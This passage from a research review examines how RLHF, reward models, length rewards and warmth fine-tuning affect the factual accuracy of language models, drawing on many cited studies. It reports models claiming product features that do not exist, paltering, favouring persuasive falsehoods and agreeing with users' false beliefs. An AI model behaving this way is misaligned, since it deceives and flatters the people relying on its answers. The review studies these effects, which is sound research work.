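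When the product lacked the feature, the share of responses claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% before RLHF to 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Averaged over the three situations, the share of statements that matched the assistant's information fell from 70.6% to 44.4%. Meanwhile, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. This set-up creates an unusually strong conflict between satisfaction and truth, because a customer who cannot check a claim has reason to be pleased by good news.

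Liang and colleagues borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. To measure this indifference, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and recorded the probability it gave to the statement being true. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and what the model asserts|

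An index near 0 means that the assertions closely follow the probabilities (or reliably reverse them, as a consistent liar's would), while an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

"Paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, also increased. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by only about 7.9% across 2,400 other advice scenarios and 4.1% on political questions. These figures are less certain than those for claims about product features, which researchers can check against a table. A language model did the labelling for paltering, and the people who checked its work barely agreed with one another (their agreement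 score was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Changing style and facts separately

Real answers usually differ in both style and content, so it is hard to tell from a reward model's scores which difference affected them. Counterfactual testing changes either the style or the content and holds the other fixed. For example, a researcher could pad "Marie Curie died in France" into "It is worth noting that, in the end, Marie Curie died in France", and separately change "France" to "London". A good reward model would score the padded version about the same as the original and score the false version lower.

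Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, test whether a reward model prefers an answer because of its length. They rewrite the answers in a pair several times, changing their length but not their meaning, and rescore them. If the model's choice reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they class the original choice as length-biased. To correct the bias, they retrain the model on the rewrites that reversed its choice, along with pairs of about equal length in which one answer has worse content.

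*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how nearly 40 reward models responded to changes in both accuracy and style. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model had almost no preference between the two short sentences and gave the long false one a 54.5% chance of beating the short true one.

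The full benchmark covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. It has three versions of each right and wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine results per question. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, chose the right answer 70.1% of the time overall. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy was 46.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from random choice.

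That last figure probably overstates the effect of style alone. In the chat portion, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed but wrong ones about 400. A wrong answer ten times as long may contain one error and a lot of correct information that the short answer omits. Style is therefore not necessarily the reason for preferring the longer answer, even if that preference could still be a mistake.

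Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the models' choices with people's. They exaggerated one feature of an answer at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness). They also rewrote the other answer in each pair, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and reward models did so more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

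The training data partly explains this. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary data, these features may appear alongside real improvements, and a reward model can learn to reward the features themselves. Rewriting answers doesn't fully separate the features from the improvements. One answer about exercise, rewritten to be longer, also gained a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about stress hormones.

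Tests from 2026 make more targeted changes. *DynaCF* (2026) reduces the preferred answer's formatting or wordiness, or softens its tone, and records how far the answer's lead shrinks and whether it disappears. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with a proposed reason for the reward model's choice, then adds the suspected feature to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one, leaving existing errors in place. The explanation gains most support if both changes affect the scores as predicted. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) instead pairs summaries with nearly identical wording so that factual differences stand out.

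Wrong answers can still receive high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step solution to a mathematics question that scored in the 99.8th percentile of all responses despite reaching the wrong answer. A short, correct solution to another question scored lower. These cases are illustrative and do not show how common the problem is.

### When preferring style is reasonable

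Some of these preferences may be justified. An explanation can help a reader understand and check an answer. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also liked lists, and reward models disagreed with them on that feature only about 15% of the time. Style can also be evidence of accuracy. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, answers in complex language had fewer factual errors than those in simple language, although the samples were small. To remove bias, Huang and colleagues estimate the bias term by assuming that true quality does not depend on the feature in question. If longer answers are better on average, subtracting the estimated length bias also removes some of the reward for quality.

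Not all reward models favour extra words. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores for five answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest, above both "It is Rome" and a longer answer that correctly added the city's nickname, and false additions lowered the score. However, the question is very easy and the reward model came from a special training method, so the result may not be typical.

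Agreement can also be the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found positive gaps of 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena when the user's factual claim was valid. Rewarding agreement in those cases also rewards accuracy, but a reward model might still learn to favor agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

Better raters would probably help. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained people with an incentive to be careful, and their own checks found several times as many errors as the crowdworkers' did. People also produced the correct answers in QuALITY, with three to five answering each question without a time limit. But skill and incentives were not enough in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their QuALITY evaluators had experience of reading and question-answering, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had three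 minutes, which may have been too short for a 5,000-token passage. The study did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so it does not show how much changing either would have helped.

### From preference to behaviour

A reward model's bias determines which styles training encourages, but the effect on accuracy also depends on the answers the assistant tends to write. By the covariance rule, a reward for length lowers accuracy only if the assistant's longer answers to a question are less often true than its shorter ones. Counterfactual tests do not measure this relationship, because researchers, rather than the assistant, write the competing answers.

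Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, even though the reward model sometimes favoured persuasive falsehoods. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and tailored feedback to what users wanted to hear. The researchers then had the reward model choose among answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer it ranked highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness chose. The reward model therefore often ranked a sycophantic answer highest when a truthful one was available.

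Similar incentives can arise when a language model replaces the human rater. The Meta researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used each rubric to train a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and compared the results with those from a rubric that emphasised the opposite value.

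After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The gap between the models trained on the values and those trained on their opposites grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and had not levelled off when the experiment ended.

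## Training experiments on length and brevity

Rewards for length mostly enter training by accident, through preference data, while developers usually add length penalties deliberately because shorter answers are cheaper and faster to produce. Researchers have studied both, but have checked factual claims mainly in the experiments that made answers longer.

### How preference training lengthens answers

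In the founding study, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after a prompt to be unhelpful, so no human judged them. RLHF increased the average answer length on all three, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

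To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide. They calculated the change in average reward within each band, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They call this average the "non-length reward gain". On WebGPT it was the 0.02 mentioned earlier, or 2% of the total gain, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

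The 2% figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so few length bands allowed a comparison. Tripling the KL penalty raised the share to 15% but reduced the total gain from 0.82 to 0.20. Results on Stack may have been better because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length, so the model had to increase its reward in other ways.

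Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone. An answer received the full reward at a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT) and less the further it was from the target. On WebGPT, the model trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. On Stack and RLCD, the length-only model's win rate was one percentage point higher than that of the model trained on the learned reward.

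The judge in these comparisons was a panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI's models. It may have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. When the researchers kept the longest of eight answers that the starting model wrote to each WebGPT question, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The model trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. When trained without a KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model added description instead. Description usually means more claims, but they did not check whether the claims were true. Their experiments establish that preference training strongly favours longer answers, but not that this lowers accuracy.

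They also tried to stop answers from getting longer. On WebGPT, a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards and a rule that ignored overlong answers each kept the average length between 120 and 128 tokens. The model trained with rescaled rewards did about as well as the ordinary RLHF model on WebGPT, winning 49% of comparisons, but it won only 41% on RLCD. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. None of these changes kept answers as short as they had been before training.

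The underlying problem was in the reward models. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model learned little from most pairs, and its most confident predictions tended to follow length even when they were wrong. Balancing the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones worked well on Stack, where the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model predicted human choices barely better than chance, and on RLCD its correlation with length hardly fell.

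### What the extra length contains

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy as well as length in their work on FLAME. Their pilot study, introduced earlier, found that a small model made slightly more errors after imitating biographies written with the help of retrieved documents. The increase was much larger when they used DPO with these biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers. Errors rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, and FActScore, the measure of factual precision, fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, errors fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7. Training a model to prefer document-based answers can apparently teach it to give more detail than its own knowledge supports.

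The main experiment started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers. It then applied standard DPO, with the model itself grading answers on how well they followed instructions. The trained model won 72.9% of comparisons with the version before DPO. Its biographies were 22% longer, and its answers to two broader sets of factual prompts were 64% longer on Alpaca Fact and 69% longer on FAVA. The last column below divides the increase in supported claims by the increase in all claims.

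| Prompts | FActScore before and after DPO | Supported claims per answer | Errors per answer | Supported share of the net increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7%, 42.3% | 21.1, 24.6 | 26.8, 35.0 | 30% |
| Alpaca Fact | 38.6%, 41.6% | 16.7, 22.9 | 29.0, 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | 54.4%, 52.9% | 21.2, 28.1 | 25.8, 26.8 | 87% |

On biographies, the model added more than twice as many errors as supported claims (8.2 versus 3.5). On Alpaca Fact, precision rose along with length, so longer answers are not always less precise. On FAVA, FActScore fell even though most of the added claims were supported. This can happen because FActScore averages the percentage of supported claims in each answer, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty.

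FLAME's remedy is to treat prompts that call for facts separately. The model first sorts the prompts, classing a request for a history of coffee as factual, for example, and a request for a story as non-factual. During supervised fine-tuning, it imitates human answers to the non-factual prompts but its own earlier answers to the factual ones, which avoids teaching it to assert things it does not know. During DPO, each factual prompt can supply an extra pair, in which the answer with the largest share of supported claims is preferred to the one with the smallest. Lin and colleagues discard a pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, because such a pair might teach the model to be accurate but unhelpful.

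The 5.6-point gain in precision and 51.2% win rate mentioned earlier come from comparing this full method with standard training. Errors per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, while supported claims rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9, so the model did not become more precise by saying less. Sorting the prompts mainly protected helpfulness. A version that applied the accuracy pairs to every prompt scored 1.8 points higher on FActScore than the version with sorting, but its win rate was 46.8%, compared with 51.7% with sorting.

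Even the full method did not remove the pressure completely. After its supervised stage, the model scored 49.5% on biographies. After DPO with the accuracy pairs, it made about 54 claims per biography instead of 39, and precision slipped to 47.9%. (A later section describes an attempt to reproduce FLAME.)

### Why later claims are less reliable

Suppose a model writing a biography states its surest facts first. Its first claim has a 95% chance of being true, its second 90%, and each later claim five percentage points less than the one before. Training rewards each true claim with one point and deducts one point for each false one. The model gains on average by adding any claim that is more likely true than false, so it stops after nine, because the tenth is equally likely to be true or false.

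Suppose a model gains one point for each true claim and loses one for each false claim. If it also gets a bonus of half a point per claim, standing in for a length reward, it raises its expected score by adding any claim with more than a 25% chance of being true. If the bonus is replaced with a penalty of half a point, a claim needs more than a 75% chance of being true to raise the expected score.

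| Reward | Claims | True on average | False on average | Precision | F1 (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Truth plus a length bonus | 14 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| Truth minus a length penalty | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.50 |

The bonus adds five claims, of which on average two are true and three are false. The model takes these claims from further down its list, but it has not forgotten anything or become worse at judging its own knowledge. Because F1 also rewards coverage, it is slightly higher for the padded answer than for the original, so a developer who relied on it would not notice the change.

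Lower precision is not always a bad sign. Precision falls whenever a new claim is less likely to be true than the average earlier claim, so even the sixth claim, with a 70% chance of being true, lowers it. The penalised answer is the most precise of the three but contains only about half as many true facts as the original.

Real models may not work through their knowledge in this order, and precision could fall for other reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested alternative explanations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and checked each claim against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, a Google search. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. Their checker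 disagreed with the majority of human annotators on about 11% of claims, so the trend is reliable only if the checker makes mistakes at similar rates in short and long answers.

Small early errors seem to have little effect on the accuracy of later claims. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, but the effect had disappeared by the claim after that. Zhao and colleagues also altered facts in opening sentences, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the text after the opening stayed at about 91%. This is good evidence about small errors, but a wrong profession would constrain the rest of a biography much more than a wrong birth date does.

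Another possibility is that models become less accurate the more they have already written. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for a section on each person's early life, varying its length, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The career section was 92.5% precise when the early-life section was about 100 words long and 92.3% precise when it was about 400.

Precision did fall when the model had to write more about a single topic. GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on their personal life. It also wrote answers that covered both topics, with 200 words on each. Precision was 82.5% for the single-topic answers and 85.4% for the two-topic answers, and other pairs of topics gave similar differences. Zhao and colleagues call this "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model runs out of facts it has learned well and turns to facts it has learned less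 well, as in the example above. This is an inference, because they could observe only GPT-4o's answers and not what it had learned, but it fits the results better than the other two explanations do.

The decline is much shallower than in the made-up example. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were still accurate. The extra claims that Llama 2 made about the same 183 people after DPO were far less accurate, although the two studies used different checkers. How much a length reward reduces accuracy probably depends on how much relevant knowledge the model has left when it has to keep writing.

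### Instructions to be brief

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for short answers made false claims more likely on questions that invite misinformation. The serious-sounding questions were based on material from satirical websites and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A model that gave a false answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders.

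Each of 17 models answered 876 such prompts, about half with neutral instructions and half with instructions to be concise. Under the concise instructions, 11 of the models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. These included GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and all three Claude models. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change.

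Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that a good rebuttal takes more words than an answer that accepts the false premise. This is plausibly part of the explanation, but a reply did not need a full rebuttal to pass. The judges in Phare, three language models voting by majority, accepted any reply that did not repeat the false story as fact, even a statement that the model knew of no such event. "I know of no such plan" would fit almost any length limit, yet the models accepted the false premise more often when asked for a brief answer. Preference training may contribute to this. As described earlier, the reward model behind Claude 2 usually scored a one-line correction below a persuasive falsehood, so training on such scores does little to teach a model to give short corrections.

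It is unclear whether newer models have the same weakness. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports results for later models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated outright, but no better at detecting false premises in questions. Berenstein does not compare concise with neutral instructions, so these results do not test the earlier finding about brevity.

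Brevity can also improve accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, asked large models for short answers to questions in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, and their accuracy rose by 26 points. But Hakim tested only 115 problems, chosen from 1,485 because small models had done better on them than large ones. If a model fails some problems partly by chance, almost any change of prompt will tend to raise its score on them. Hakim did not test a differently worded prompt with no length limit, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect. In reading comprehension, perhaps the most informative case, the advantage of small models did not shrink under the limit. Hakim suggests that those questions require a model to combine several sentences of a passage, so longer answers helped.

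All this evidence comes from prompting models to be brief, which shows what they leave out when short of space but does not change the models themselves. Training could have a different effect, because a model rewarded for answers both brief and correct might learn to write the short corrections that the models in Phare often failed to give.

### Training with length penalties

Most training experiments on brevity use mathematics, where researchers can check answers automatically and models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of shortening that reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the simplest, a correct answer scores one point minus a small penalty for each token, and a wrong answer scores zero. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning for correctness alone,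 starting with the easiest test.

| Test | Tokens without and with the penalty | Reduction | Accuracy without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 1,921, 421 | 78% | 85.1%, 76.1% |
| MATH500 | 4,166, 3,069 | 26% | 86.1%, 84.3% |
| AMC23 (competition) | 6,953, 5,336 | 23% | 76.1%, 74.5% |
| AIME25 (harder competition) | 11,202, 10,160 | 9% | 25.0%, 23.3% |

The two versions used slightly different training algorithms, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. But on GSM8K, the penalised model also scored 5.1 points lower than the model before any of this training. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty does the most harm on hard problems, which need long reasoning. Their results only partly support this, because accuracy fell by far the most on the easiest test, where the penalty removed nearly four-fifths of the text. The loss seems to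 depend at least as much on how much text is removed as on how hard the problems are. It is also avoidable, since their own method, which compares lengths only among correct answers, kept GSM8K accuracy at 85.0% with 37% fewer tokens.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a harsher case, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model received one point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token whether it was right or wrong. After 50 steps of GRPO, its GSM8K answers had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the shorter answers reduced the length penalty by 0.245 points each, while the lower accuracy reduced the reward by only 0.183. The answers had also been short to begin with, so there was little padding to remove before training cut into the working.

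When answers contain padding, a length penalty can shorten them early in training with almost no loss of accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracks the correlation between length and correctness during training with penalties of three strengths. At first the correlation was negative, meaning that longer answers were more often wrong, so favoring shorter answers also favored correct ones. As training went on, the correlation weakened, and the penalty began to remove reasoning that the model needed. This is a measured example of the changing covariance described in the section on theory. Stronger penalties also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

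Some training shortens answers without reducing accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models first for accuracy, regardless of answer length, and then for conciseness. Answers became 54% shorter in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 and 40% shorter in a 7-billion-parameter version, with accuracy preserved. The second phase needed problems that the model could solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there would be no correct short answers to reinforce.

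Reward models can now also push language models towards brevity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, penalise wordiness instead and can score a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

These training experiments score the final answer to a mathematics problem, so they show that a length penalty can remove necessary reasoning. They do not test whether a length penalty makes a model repeat misinformation. To test that, researchers would need to train one model with a brevity reward and one without, then ask both the kind of question used in Phare.

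### What a shorter answer leaves out

The findings on length and brevity are compatible if some parts of an answer are more dispensable than others. In a biography, the least certain details tend to come last and nothing else depends on them, so stopping early removes mostly doubtful claims and raises the answer's precision.

A correction is different, because the rest of the answer depends on it. The user who asked which country would send elite units to France wanted the name of a country, so the statement that no such plan exists looks like an extra. A model that trims its answer to what was requested will keep the name and drop the correction, leaving one short false claim and a precision of zero.

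Pressure to be brief can also remove qualifications. "This drug lowers blood pressure in most adults, but not during pregnancy" could be dangerous without its second half. Claim-by-claim scoring may miss the omission, since the shorter sentence can still match a reference that describes the drug's usual effect. The evidence is weaker for qualifications than for corrections, because Phare tested whether models accepted false stories and did not count missing caveats.

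The same reward for length can therefore lower accuracy on one kind of prompt and raise it on another, as the covariance rule implies. A bonus for length is likely to lower accuracy on biographies of obscure people, while a penalty is likely to lower it on questions that contain a false premise. A developer who tested a brevity reward only on biographies would see precision improve and could miss that the model was accepting false premises more often.

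Treating each kind of prompt separately avoids having to choose one length for all of them. Lin and colleagues added accuracy pairs for factual prompts to standard DPO. Although these pairs contained no target for length, biographies became 7% shorter and errors per biography fell from 35.0 to 30.3, while answers to general instructions stayed almost exactly the same length.

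## Training experiments on warm tone

A model can add a sentence of sympathy to an answer without changing any of its claims, whereas a reward for length changes how many claims the answer makes. To test whether a warmer tone affects accuracy in practice, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound friendlier and compared them with the originals. They expected a loss of accuracy because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. A model that learns from human writing may associate friendly wording with agreement, so training it to sound friendlier could also make it agree more often.

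### Rewriting conversations to sound warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six types of exchange, including factual questions, technical help and refusals, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewrites.

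The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate whether a text was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' answers warmer.

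Each model answered 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to sound like questions about a relative). It also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded against reference answers.

The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a check of this scoring against two human raters. On 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one rater 90% of the time and with the other 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 96% of the time. GPT-4o had instructions to accept an answer if any part of it matched the reference, so friendly padding alone should not have caused it to mark a correct answer wrong.

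The warm models made more errors on all four question sets. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjustment for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points. In one of the new errors, a user asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, and the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

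Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

When the user stated a false belief, the gap in error rates was 11 points. In the preprint's analysis, the warm models' error rate was already 7.6 points higher on the same questions without the false belief, so only 3.4 points of the gap were extra sycophancy.

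### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher for warm models than for the originals, but the average increase was below 10 points on every question set. The range fits some combinations of model and context better than it fits the averages. The preprint lists results for these combinations, pooled across the four question sets. The increases run from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and a little over a third are 10 points or more. The table shows some of these results.

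| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the gaps above 10 points came from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. User sadness widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the 11.9-point average does not reflect a consistent effect across models.

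Publicity for the study emphasised the upper end of the range. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeated the range of 10 to 30 percentage points as a general finding, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced that warmth training made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Percentages and percentage points are different measures. In the worst case in the table, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points but a relative loss of 36%.

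### Other possible causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for such damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. Scores barely changed, except that the MMLU score of Llama-8b, the smallest model, fell from 63.8% to 55.2%.

General damage therefore seems unlikely to explain the larger models' errors. But the comparison is imperfect because the knowledge and mathematics tests used a temperature of 0.2 and the main tests used 0.8. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random, so if training made correct answers slightly less probable, the damage might show only at 0.8.

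Differences in length explain little of the increase in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and longer answers were slightly more accurate, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The adjustment may be too small, because warm answers use some of their characters for reassurance, which leaves fewer for facts.

A drop in refusals may explain part of the medical result for the two Llama models. The researchers excluded refusals from the scores, except on the disinformation questions, where refusing counted as correct. The original Llama-70b refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version refused 50. If all the warm version's additional answers were wrong, they would account for about four points of its increase in errors on MedQA. Refusals fell similarly in Llama-8b but not in the other three models.

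The most informative control trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. Depending on the model and context, the cold models ranged from 3 points less accurate than the originals to 13 points more accurate. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

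This control also helps with a weakness in the rewriting. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 warm rewrites with the originals, so GPT-4o may have altered facts in others. According to the preprint, they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the first rewrite would probably be missing from the cold replies too, yet training on those did little harm. But the second rewrite could have removed false or excessive reassurance that the first had added.

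The warm and cold replies also differed in more than friendliness. For the warm rewrites, Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, and a model trained on those replies might learn to validate beliefs as well. For the cold rewrites, they asked for efficient, clear information, which may explain why Llama-70b became 7 points more accurate on plain questions after cold training. They acknowledge that the two styles may differ in other ways, but argue that the opposite results make warmth the probable cause of the errors. The evidence supports that conclusion for the trained habits as a group, but doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

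Finally, they used a system prompt, a standing instruction for the whole conversation, to ask the original models to be warm. The results were weaker and less consistent. In the preprint, the prompt made Qwen-32b less accurate in all 18 combinations of context and belief, by 1.6 to 11.8 points, but it made Llama-70b more accurate in 15 of them. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found similar variation with prompted characters. More agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of thirteen models, but one of the other four showed a moderate trend in the opposite direction.

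### How far the result applies

The models learned by imitating warm replies. Training them with a reward for warmth instead could have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how developers combined it with a reward for accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of adding warmth would have the same result. They argue that their result matters even if large developers have better methods, because many makers of companionship and counselling apps are likely to use similarly simple fine-tuning.

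They also say the effect could be larger in the real world than in their tests, because companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than the ordinary ones in ShareGPT. It could also be smaller, because people may rarely combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question. Their newest models date from 2024, and they did not test whether current models would respond to the training in the same way.

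### A control with the original replies

The study did not include models fine-tuned on the original ShareGPT replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Using a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, they trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

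They also built a set of 4,803 examples from material similar to their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the context: direct for mathematics and logic, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table gives the average change in accuracy for the three models, in percentage points.

| Test | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm replies | Matched to tests, all warm | Matched to tests, varied tone |
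|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 | −1 | −2 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

On these tests, training on warm ShareGPT replies reduced accuracy no more than training on the originals did. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than to warmth. The small losses with matched data fit this explanation. However, some of the matched examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, which probably gave the models practice at the tests. The matched set also had no neutral version, so it cannot isolate the effect of warmth.

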